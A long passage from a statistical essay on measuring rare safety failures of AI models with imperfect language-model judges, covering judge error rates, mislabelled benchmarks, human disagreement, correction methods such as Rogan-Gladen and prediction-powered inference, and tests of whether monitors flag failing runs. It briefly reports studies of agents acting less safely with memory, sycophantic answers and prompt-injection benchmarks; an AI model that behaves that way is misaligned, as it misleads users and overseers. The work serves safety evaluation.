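The last calculation assumed that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Such errors make the difference between the models look smaller than it is. In the example, the new model fails half as often as the old one, but its flag rate is only 4% lower.

If the judge makes more errors on one model than on another, the models can appear to fail at different rates when they don't. Suppose an old and a new model both fail in 1 of 1,000 runs, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the old model's harmless runs and 0.5% of the new model's, because the new model phrases its refusals more plainly. The flag rates are then 1.09% and 0.59%, so the new model appears to fail about half as often. With about 4,100 runs per model, evaluators would have an 80% chance of finding this false improvement statistically significant, and more runs would increase that chance.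 Even if the new model really failed twice as often as the old one, it would still look safer, with a flag rate of 0.68%.

In the running example, a much smaller discrepancy is enough to hide the improvement. If the judge's false positive rate were 1% for the old model and 1.045% for the new one, the two flag rates would be equal even though the new model fails half as often. To detect that discrepancy directly, evaluators would need more than 600,000 harmless runs per model with trustworthy human labels. At these failure rates, adding runs isn't enough to make a comparison of raw flags credible.

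*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested whether AI agents behave less safely when they keep a memory of earlier tasks. A human checked the judge's labels on 855 pairs of responses, each pair having one response written with memory and one without. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses written without memory (35 of 772) and 16.5% of those written with it (112 of 678). By the human's labels, memory raised the share of unsafe responses from 9.7% to 20.7%, a difference of 11 percentage points. By the judge's labels, the share rose from 13.3% to 33.6%, a difference of 20 points, so the judge's errors nearly doubled the measured effect.

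When errors are mostly false positives, researchers often describe the measured rates as upper bounds. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, concludes that its safety improvement is, if anything, underestimated. However, upper bounds on two rates do not limit the difference between them. The conclusion follows if the judge's false positive rate is the same with and without the defence, which a pooled check of 500 responses cannot establish. The memory study shows how far the two false positive rates can diverge.

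Several features of a model's replies could cause such a divergence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, lists evidence that language-model judges respond to length, formatting and the order of answers, and may favour text that resembles their own. Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a judge picks the better of two answers, so it does not directly give error rates for harm labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cites findings that apologetic or verbose phrasing changes safety verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment where starting a reply with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Developers often change these features when they retrain a model to refuse more politely.

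An improvement in safety can raise the false positive rate. If a retrained agent resists more attacks, more of its harmless runs will contain a failed attack, and the detector of hijacked agents flagged such runs almost twice as often as ordinary ones. The judge can also change while the models stay the same. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to one judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. Comparing a model scored before the upgrade with one scored afterwards would have shown a large decline that never happened. Scoring both models' saved replies with the same version of the judge prevents this error, but not the errors that come from the replies themselves. Such differences in error rates also distort comparisons between groups of runs.

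### How accurate are judges on safety tasks?

Most studies validate a judge by comparing its labels with human ones on a few hundred replies. Many report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and one human on 185 replies, which were deliberately chosen to include extra unsafe ones. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the judge received a summary of the expected unsafe answer. It agreed with one human annotator on 96% of 100 examples and with another on 95%, while the two humans agreed with each other on 97%.

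Such figures are hard to apply to rare failures because kappa depends on how common failures are in the sample. If half the runs in a sample were failures, the running judge would have a kappa of 0.89. On the runs in the running example, its kappa would be 0.15, with the same true and false positive rates. Evaluators therefore need the two error rates separately. They can be calculated for three of the studies:

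| Study | Responses checked | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 98% | 14% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 855 | 95% | 4.5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 99% | 17% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) | 270 | 87% | 13% |

The last study, which examined how tense and language affect a model's safety, reports a false positive rate of 3.7%. That figure appears to be the share of all 270 responses that the judge wrongly flagged. Human experts rated only about 75 of those responses safe, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Evaluators who entered 3.7% into the flag-rate formula would greatly underestimate the number of false flags.

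All four false positive rates are well above the 1% in the running example. If the lowest, 4.5%, held for a model that fails in 1 of 1,000 runs, only about 2% of flagged runs would be real failures. The samples probably contained more difficult cases than ordinary traffic does, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be lower. But a few hundred responses are too few to confirm a very low rate. Evaluators need 2,995 harmless runs without a single false flag to show that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.1%, by the same calculation as for a clean safety test.

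*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. People labelled 6,642 replies from four models to harmful requests, most of them under attacks designed to break the models' safeguards. On a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, four widely used safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the reply. When the harmful requests had no added attack, HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of one model's replies and 58% of another's.

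People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, so these results do not give ordinary error rates. That selection removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would label correctly. The paper's counts show that humans considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its description of the scores agrees with the counts.) The study is strong evidence that a second judge cannot be relied on to correct the first judge's mistaken flags. For some requests, the judges almost unanimously disagreed with the humans.

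The direction of the errors also varies. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, in Fanar's case by up to twenty to one. ChatGPT did the opposite. Its safety filter also stopped it from judging some cases, disproportionately harmful ones, so dropping unlabelled runs from an analysis would remove real failures. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge returned no label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the analysis counted them as not matching the unsafe answer. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be fifty times as many unlabelled responses as failures.

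A judge may also not apply the definition of harm that evaluators give it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges with new information and altered safety definitions. The judges could use new information, but their verdicts seldom changed when the information or the definition conflicted with their built-in standard of safety. A developer who narrows the definition of harm in a judge's prompt therefore cannot assume that the labels will match the new definition.

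### Defects in benchmark labels

Some benchmarks come with fixed labels, and these contain mistakes too. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 agent runs in *ATBench* (2026) before its release and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on five runs, four of them from unsafe to safe. A 0.5% error rate hardly matters in a benchmark that contains many harmful runs and tests whether judges can recognise them. In a sample where 1 in 1,000 runs is a failure, the same error rate would produce about five wrong labels for every real failure. The reviewers also made 165 corrections to the finer labels, such as the type of failure, in 129 of the unsafe runs.

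Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found more serious defects. They ran Jev, a commercial classifier, on 44 benchmarks for alignment failures and inspected cases where it confidently disagreed with the official label. The audit changed the status of the labels in eight benchmarks, four because the scoring rule or judge was defective and four because the labels depended on information missing from the text being judged.

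In one part of SycophancyEval, which tests whether a model shifts its answers towards a user's opinion, the label depends only on whether the answer is correct. A model that gets the answer wrong for some other reason therefore counts as sycophantic. In Open-Prompt-Injection, which tests whether a model follows instructions an attacker has hidden in its input, the label depends on how accurately the model performs the attacker's task. A model that follows the instructions but does the task badly can count as having resisted. Both defects would produce errors that differ between models, making weaker models look more sycophantic on the first test and more secure on the second.

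Guo and colleagues found that two judges using the official instructions for AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, agreed with a kappa of only 0.05. The official automatic scorer for StrongREJECT agreed well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. On HarmBench, Jev agreed with individual annotators (0.75) about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.74). Guo and colleagues chose the items to inspect from confident disagreements, so their findings do not show what share of all labels is wrong.

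Even when a benchmark's labels are correct, a model could score well without recognising any danger. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined six benchmarks for judging whether a pictured situation is dangerous. In one, the unsafe images tended to be larger. A rule that classified every image with a side longer than 640 pixels as unsafe was right 82.3% of the time, and it matched or beat six of seven commercial models. On a corrected set of images, the rule did no better than chance.

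*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that general benchmarks copy labels from older ones, including the mistakes. It used the pattern of right and wrong answers from 114 models to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

Wrong labels also account for a growing share of apparent failures as models improve. In one part of *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, 31% to 37% of the errors by the five most accurate models were on images that two judges considered mislabelled. The same should happen in safety tests, since real failures become rarer while the label errors remain.

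### When people disagree about harm

A judge's true and false positive rates are defined against the truth, but evaluators normally measure them against human labels. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) points out that in real data we can observe how often people agree with each other, but not how their labels relate to the truth. In the public datasets it examined, agreement between raters (kappa) ranged from 0.09 to 0.94.

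Some disagreements are slips, as when a rater misreads a reply, presses the wrong button, or labels the user's request instead of the model's response. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 19 people rated safety in two phases. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier labels at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

Other disagreements are about what counts as harm, and careful reading doesn't resolve them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) asked board-certified psychiatrists whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The psychiatrists did not reach reliable consensus, which the study attributes to different clinical and ethical frameworks rather than carelessness.

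Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, also distinguish vague rules from conflicting values. For example, a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a model may quote such language in a history lesson. Clearer wording can fix that, but the choice of wording may itself favour one set of values. Training and quality control help only with annotators' slips.

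Majority voting works well against accidental errors if raters make them independently. Suppose three raters each have the same error rates as the judge in the running example. At least two of them would flag 97% of failures and 0.03% of harmless runs, and the share of correct flags would rise from 8% to 77%. Voting does not resolve disagreement about what counts as harmful. Suppose 1 in 1,000 runs is harmful by anyone's standard, and another 5 in 1,000 are borderline cases that half of all people consider harmful. The failure rate is 0.1% under a narrow definition that excludes the borderline cases and 0.6% under a wide one that includes them. A small panel will label the borderline cases almost at random, and a different panel will label them differently, so reporting both rates is more informative than reporting a single rate based on a majority vote.

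Borderline cases are common in some datasets. In the 2023 study, raters were almost evenly split on about a quarter of conversations. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.55). Classifiers trained on the new labels still had a slightly higher average score than those trained on the originals (0.811 versus 0.800).

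Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how many raters such tasks need, apparently in *Forest vs Tree* by Pandita, Korn, Welty and Homan. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that they built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They made one simulated model worse than another by a known amount, then tested thousands of ways to divide a budget between examples and raters. The usual three to five raters per example were often too few for a reproducible comparison, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they were divided well between examples and raters.

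The best split between examples and raters depended on the measure. Having many examples and few raters worked better for agreement with the majority vote, while the full spread of opinion required fewer examples and many more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per example can be even higher when the simulation tracks each rater's habits across examples. For one measure, it rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

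The figure of 1,000 ratings does not apply to rare failures. If ten people each rated the same 100 randomly chosen runs from a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance that none of those runs contained a failure. Extra raters are more useful on flagged runs, where a disputed label can change the result.

Mistakes in the human labels also distort the judge's measured error rates. Suppose human labellers catch every failure but wrongly mark 1 in 200 harmless runs as harmful, independently of the judge. In a random sample from the running example, only about 17% of the runs they mark as harmful are real failures. The judge flags 90% of the real failures but only 1% of the mislabelled runs, so its measured true positive rate is about 16% instead of 90%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human disagreement makes the reference labels noisy on subjective tasks such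 as safety, and suggest that future methods may have to treat the true label as unobserved.

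## How can a noisy judge still support a valid conclusion?

The flag rate includes both real failures and false flags, but evaluators who know the judge's error rates can work out how much each contributes. They usually estimate those rates from a calibration set, a sample of runs that both the judge and trusted humans have labelled. Even if the human labels are correct, evaluators can learn far more about a rare failure from some ways of using them than from others.

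### Subtracting the false flags

Solving the flag-rate formula for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the running example, it gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is exactly 0.1%.

But evaluators have to estimate the false positive rate, and a small error in that estimate can be as large as a failure rate this low. If they estimate 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, twice the true figure. If they estimate 1.1%, the corrected rate is −0.01%, which is impossible. Errors of this size are normal when the estimate comes from 1,000 harmless runs, because the judge raises ten false flags on average, and nine or eleven are almost as likely as ten.

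Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. With *f* for the flag rate among *n* judged runs, *p* for the failure rate, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the numbers of harmless runs and failures in the calibration set, it is

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *p*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

The three variance terms come from the flag rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate. If the judge labels 100,000 runs and the calibration set has 1,000 harmless runs and 100 failures, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the failure rate. The false positive rate accounts for 99% of the variance, and the estimate is negative about 40% of the time.

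Lee and colleagues recommend a confidence interval that is cut off at 0 and 1, since rates outside that range are impossible. If the judge performs exactly as expected on these 100,000 runs, the 95% interval is 0 to 0.72%. This is less precise than ignoring the judge and having humans label 1,100 random runs, which would typically find one failure and give an exact interval ending at 0.5%.

Setting negative estimates to zero can also mislead readers who see only the point estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flag rate below 3.2% became an estimate of zero. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 94 is 0.7% to 9%, so a zero may only reflect uncertainty in the false positive rate. The 2026 paper included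 this uncertainty in its intervals. In the running example, evaluators who set negative estimates to zero and gave no interval would report a failure rate of zero in about four out of ten evaluations.

Correcting for the judge's errors can make an estimate worse when there are too few calibration labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 epidemiological result that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. In the running example, this happens when the calibration set has fewer than about 130 harmless runs. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten runs with each true label to decide how to divide the remaining calibration labels. For rare failures, the pilot would need to be much larger, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will flag none of the pilot's ten harmless runs about 90% of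 the time. The best division in the running example is about 330 harmless runs for every failure, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate.

### A certification test with an adjusted limit

To test whether the failure rate is below a limit, Feng and colleagues use a small set of runs with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's labels. From the small set, evaluators estimate the judge's two error rates. They then convert the limit *L* on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate,

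*L*′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *L*,

and lower it to allow for chance. At a 5% significance level, they certify the model if its flag rate is below

*L*′ − 1.645 √[*L*′(1 − *L*′)/*n* + *L*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − *L*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀].

The terms under the root correspond to those in the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate. With fewer human labels, these terms grow and the cut-off becomes stricter, so measuring the judge poorly usually leads to the developer being denied a certificate rather than to an unsafe model passing.

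Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 0.2% and the calibration set is a random 1,000 runs, in which the judge flags the only failure and 10 of the 999 harmless runs. With 100,000 judged runs, the limit on the flag rate is 1.2% and the cut-off for a certificate is 0.68%. The model's flag rate is 1.09%, so it gets no certificate, although its failure rate is half the limit. Even a model that never fails would have a flag rate of 1% and get no certificate.

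Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of false certification is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square roots of *n*, *m*₀ and *m*₁. They describe this as a finite-sample guarantee but do not give the size of the remainder. When the calibration set contains only one failure, *m*₁ is 1 and the remainder need not be small.

They tested the method first on synthetic data, with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. They then used three public datasets. On Jigsaw and Hate Speech, small language models classified online comments as toxic or hateful, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. On SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe reply by the model Alpaca-7B. In 1,000 repetitions of each experiment, the false certification rate stayed within about 5%. With a good judge, the test certified acceptable models more often than a test on the human labels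 alone. It certified them much less often than an "oracle" version that was given the judge's exact error rates.

One of their worked examples shows how a small calibration set can go wrong. A classifier mislabelled 41% of tweets, which was over the 30% limit. In the calibration set of 25 tweets, the judge wrongly flagged nine of the 17 that the classifier had labelled correctly, giving an estimated false positive rate of 53%. The judge flagged only 45% of the large set, and the test certified the classifier. The Rogan-Gladen correction would have given a failure rate of −17%. A flag rate below the estimated false positive rate is a sign that the calibration is wrong, and evaluators should look for the cause before treating the low flag rate as evidence of safety.

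Their Theorem 5.4 says when the judge is worth using at all. If judge labels are unlimited and the calibration set is a large random sample, the test has more power than human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [*L*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*p* + (1 − *L*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *p*)] / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

For a failure rate of 0.1%, a limit of 0.2% and a judge that catches 90% of failures, this requires a false positive rate below about 0.045%. The judge in the running example has a rate more than 20 times as high. Even a judge that caught every failure would need a rate below 0.1%. With the synthetic test's limit of 25% and a failure rate of half that, a judge that catches 90% of failures could wrongly flag up to about 5.5% of harmless runs. The published results therefore provide little evidence about failures that occur in 1 of 1,000 runs. The paper also warns that its normal approximations may lose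 precision for rare failures or very small calibration sets, and suggests exact Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

Outside knowledge about the judge can replace some human labels. Feng and colleagues found that limiting the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range increased power, most of all with fewer than 50 human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into a maximum-likelihood estimate and reports that this lowers variance when labels are scarce but adds a minor bias. For a rare failure, the range would have to be extremely narrow. In the running example, a range of 0.99% to 1.01% for the judge's false positive rate would be enough, but confirming it would take nearly four million labelled harmless runs. If the assumed range is wrong, the test can certify unsafe models more often than it should.

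### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach in 2023, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Evaluators do not need to estimate the judge's error rates separately. They take the flag rate in the large set and subtract the judge's average error in the calibration set:

estimate = flag rate in the large set − (flag rate in the calibration set − human failure rate in the calibration set).

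If the calibration set is a random sample of the same runs, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples it also has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate for any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

For rare failures, using human labels to correct the judge's estimate can still give a much higher variance than using the human labels alone. The variance of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and the humans disagree. In the running example, they disagree on about 1% of runs, while only 0.1% of runs are failures. With the same number of human labels, the corrected estimate therefore has about ten times the variance.

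The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human failure rate in the calibration set + *λ* × (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the calibration set).

A weight *λ* of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With plenty of judge labels, the best weight is the share of flagged runs that are failures minus the share of unflagged runs that are failures. For the running judge this is 8.3% − 0.01%, or about 0.08. Suppose that 1,000 calibration runs contain one failure and 14 flags, three more flags than expected. Plain PPI then estimates the failure rate as 1.089% − (1.4% − 0.1%), or −0.21%. With the weight of 0.08, the estimate is 0.1% + 0.08 × (1.089% − 1.4%), or about 0.07%.

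Because ignoring the judge is one of the options, the best weight can't do worse than human labels alone. With this judge it doesn't do much better either, reducing the variance by only 7%. The next table gives the number of human labels needed for a standard error of 0.025 percentage points, a quarter of the failure rate, if judge labels are unlimited and the calibration set is random:

| Method | Judge with a false positive rate of 1% | Judge with a false positive rate of 0.01% |
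|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 202,000 | 3,750 |
| Plain PPI | 160,000 | 3,200 |
| Tuned PPI | 14,800 | 3,040 |

Both judges catch 90% of failures. With the stricter judge, every method saves at least three-quarters of the human labels, so reducing false positives matters far more than which formula is used. The last three figures in the right-hand column are optimistic, because a few thousand random runs contain only three or four failures and the formulas assume many more.

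The simulations by Chen and colleagues show larger differences between the methods, but for common outcomes, with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judges were right 60% to 80% of the time. Tuned PPI intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. With the worst judges, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI intervals.

Evaluators also have to estimate the weight from the data. A random calibration set of 1,000 runs from the model in our running example has no failures 37% of the time. The estimated weight is then zero, and so are the estimated failure rate and its standard error. The textbook interval breaks down in the same way after a test with no failures. In this case, evaluators have to use an exact upper bound from the human labels.

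### Checking the flagged runs by hand

All the methods so far use most of their human labels on ordinary harmless runs. If people instead check every run the judge flags, nobody has to estimate the false positive rate. In the running example, they would check about 1,089 of 100,000 runs and confirm 90 failures. Those 90 failures put the failure rate above 0.075% with 95% confidence, however many others the judge missed.

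The upper limit is harder to establish, because the other 98,911 runs contain 10 failures that nobody has seen. Suppose reviewers check a random 1,000 of these unflagged runs and find no failures, as they would about 90% of the time. By the calculation for a clean test, up to 0.3% of the unflagged runs could still be failures, which is almost 300 runs, or three times as many failures as the reviewers confirmed. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 2,900 checks without a failure, and a developer would need roughly that many to show that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

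In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for users, the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not help here, because it gives an estimate of zero or less when the flag rate is zero. The study estimated that the judge caught about 20% of defects, counted by type rather than by individual case. If the judge had caught each defect independently with that probability, it would have had only a 0.6% chance of missing all 23. The defects in that batch probably had something in common that the judge did not detect.

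### Where the labelled failures come from

If evaluators know the judge's true positive rate, they can estimate the missed failures without searching for them. Dividing the 90 confirmed failures by a rate of 0.9 gives an estimated total of 100. But a random calibration set is a poor way to measure that rate, because 1,000 runs contain only one failure on average, which is too few for a useful estimate. Collecting 100 failures this way would take about 100,000 human labels, enough to measure the failure rate directly.

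Evaluators can plant more failures in the calibration set by writing harmful replies themselves, reusing confirmed failures from older models, or provoking the model with attacks. They can also choose prompts on which failures are likely. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 such failures. The exact 95% interval for its true positive rate is 82% to 95%, so the 90 confirmed failures among the flagged runs imply a total of 95 to 109. Checking 1,000 unflagged runs gave an upper limit of almost 400. Including random variation in which runs fail, the standard error of the failure rate is about 0.011 percentage points. Evaluators would need about 82,000 human labels on randomly chosen runs to match that, compared with the 1,189 labels used here.

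Planted failures help much less with the plain Rogan-Gladen correction, because its uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. They are useful once people have removed the false flags.

This saving depends on the judge catching planted failures as often as real ones. More generally, the judge's errors must depend only on whether a run is truly a failure, and not on its style, the model that produced it or how evaluators found it. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate then remains unbiased even if failures are much more common in the calibration set than in the test. PPI lacks this property. If half the calibration runs were failures and evaluators did not reweight the sample, plain PPI would estimate the running model's failure rate at 5.6%.

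The assumption can fail without evaluators noticing. Failures written by a person may be more blatant than those the model produces on its own, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Evaluators who collect failures by checking the judge's own flags will measure a true positive rate of 100%, because the collection contains only failures the judge caught. They need a source of failures that does not depend on the judge.

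Fiedler studied what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them to correct its results for another. In simulations with a weak judge, corrected comparisons were more biased than raw ones once the judge's accuracy differed enough between the models. In a case study using biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, one judge, Mistral Large, had a true positive rate minus false positive rate of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using shared error rates in one biology comparison led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better.

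The same could happen with human-checked flags. Suppose a model has 100 failures, and retraining makes them subtler, so that the judge catches 45% of them instead of 90%. The number of confirmed failures drops from 90 to 45 while the failure rate stays the same. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's performance separately on each model before sharing any calibration. Sharing requires that the difference between models be statistically compatible with zero, but meeting that condition does not prove that sharing is safe.

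*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) took a cautious approach, correcting each of two test conditions separately and carrying the uncertainty in the error rates through to the difference. The resulting interval included zero, so the paper concluded that the correction could not support a headline result. It did not use a separate audit of 288 cases for PPI, because nothing showed that the judge's errors there matched its errors in the comparison. It also counted how many labels would have to change to erase each difference, and found that seven of 600 were enough for one comparison.

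### Combining several imperfect judges

Evaluators with few human labels might try using several judges to check one another. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes how the method treats the true labels as unobserved and estimates how common each one is and how often each judge confuses one label with another. Statisticians call this a latent-class model.

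With three judges and yes-or-no labels, there are seven unknowns: the failure rate, three true positive rates and three false positive rates. The judges' votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are independent. This is just enough to solve for the unknowns if the judges do better than chance and make their mistakes independently of one another given the true label.

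Suppose three such judges each have the error rates of the running judge. In 100,000 runs, all three flag about 73 of the 100 failures. All three flag a harmless run about once in a million, which gives about 0.1 false alarms in 100,000 runs. Almost every run flagged by all three would therefore be a real failure, and the model could estimate the failure rate without any human labels.

This result fails when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 runs is a harmless reply that quotes dangerous text, and each judge flags 90% of such replies. Each judge's overall false positive rate can still be 1%. The latent-class model cannot distinguish these replies from failures, because the votes look the same. Its estimated failure rate would be 0.2% for the running model and 0.1% for a model that never fails. Failures that every judge misses look like ordinary harmless runs, which makes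 the estimate too low.

Language-model judges share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the design-effect formula for clustered runs, nine such judges provide about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Those items were probably harder than typical evaluation runs, but a tiny fraction of such cases is enough to make a safety test go wrong.

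*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes the dependence to shared training data, model families and later training. Using a different kind of judge may not remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, the commercial classifier used in the benchmark audit by Guo and colleagues, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The study could not establish why, though disagreement among the human raters may account for some of the apparent errors.

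If evaluators don't assume that the judges' errors are independent, the votes alone do not determine the failure rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows the errors to depend on one another in any way, and obtains a range of possible rates instead of a single estimate. With no other assumptions, that range is 0 to 100%, because any failure rate can produce the same votes if the judges respond the same way to failures and harmless runs. Evaluators need outside information to narrow the range, such as a believable limit on the judges' error rates or some human labels.

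A panel can still show reviewers where to look first. In the example with quoted text, all three judges flag about 146 runs, and reviewers could check them all and find that half are harmless. Reviewers who see only the runs on which judges disagree would miss these errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* points out that a score based on disagreement is zero when the judges are unanimous, whether they are right or wrong. Reviewers therefore have to check some unanimous verdicts too, including some on runs that no judge flagged.

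## How can one test whether failures concentrate in a particular group of runs?

Evaluators who have found some failures or flags can then test for enrichment, a higher share of failures in one group of runs than in the rest. The group could be the runs flagged by a monitor (a system that checks a model's behaviour for signs of misbehaviour), all runs on one topic or in one language, or the 5% of runs with the highest risk scores.

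Testing for enrichment helps engineers find the causes of failures, as it did in Mythos 5's training. It also shows whether a monitor works, since the runs a working monitor flags should contain more failures than the same number of runs chosen at random. This test compares groups of runs, unlike enriched sampling, which estimates an overall rate.

### The hypergeometric test

Suppose a model fails in 20 of 10,000 runs, twice the rate in the running example, and that a monitor marked 500 of the runs before anyone knew which were failures. Assume for now that the labels are correct and the runs are independent.

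| | Failures | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the monitor | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Not marked | 15 | 9,485 | 9,500 |
| All runs | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

If the marks had nothing to do with failure, the 20 failures would be a random draw from the 10,000 runs. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. There are C(10,000, 20) possible draws, and C(500, *k*) × C(9,500, 20 − *k*) of them put exactly *k* failures in the group. The probability of *k* failures in the group is therefore

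P(*k*) = C(500, *k*) × C(9,500, 20 − *k*) / C(10,000, 20).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Its mean is 20 × 500/10,000, or one failure in the group. The p-value is the probability of five or more failures, which is 0.25% (0.22% for exactly five, 0.03% for six and very little beyond that). This is strong evidence that the monitor's marks are related to failure.

This calculation is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test, used earlier to compare two models. Pedersen (1996), in *Fishing for Exactness*, recounts Fisher's original example of a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She received eight cups, four of each kind, and had to pick the four with milk first. A guesser gets all four right 1.4% of the time. Pedersen takes three correct cups as evidence that she was not guessing, but a guesser gets at least three right 24% of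 the time.

Pedersen recommends the exact test for finding pairs of words that occur together. Most pairs are rare even in a text of more than a million words, and large-sample tests are unreliable when the expected counts are small. The expected count here is one, so a normal approximation would give a p-value of about 0.002%, more than 100 times too small.

When the group is a small part of the data, a few failures can be enough for a significant result. If a model failed twice in 10,000 runs and both failures were among the 500 marked runs, the p-value would again be 0.25%. By comparison, a test between two models with equal numbers of runs needs at least five failures to reach significance. However, evaluators must define the group before they see which runs failed, because any two failures have something in common that could be used to define a group afterwards. If they define several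 groups, they also need to correct for multiple tests.

### How labelling errors hide enrichment

Suppose the judge from the running example labels the same runs. In the group, it flags 90% of the five failures and 1% of the 495 harmless runs, or 9.45 runs on average. It flags an average of 108.35 runs outside the group. The group therefore has 1.6 times as many flags as expected from its size, while it has five times as many failures as expected.

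| | Correct labels | Labels from the running judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures or flags in the group | 5 | 9.45 on average |
| Failures or flags in all runs | 20 | 117.8 on average |
| Number expected in the group by chance | 1 | 5.89 |
| Enrichment | 5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Typical p-value | 0.25% | 14% |
| Power at the 5% level | 79% | 35% |

The p-value of 14% applies when nine of the 118 flags are in the group. With ten, it would be 7%, which is still not significant. The power figures assume that the model fails in 1% of marked runs and 0.16% of the others, as in the first table.

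If the judge makes errors at the same rate everywhere, the enrichment that evaluators see is roughly

1 + (share of flags that are real failures) × (true enrichment − 1).

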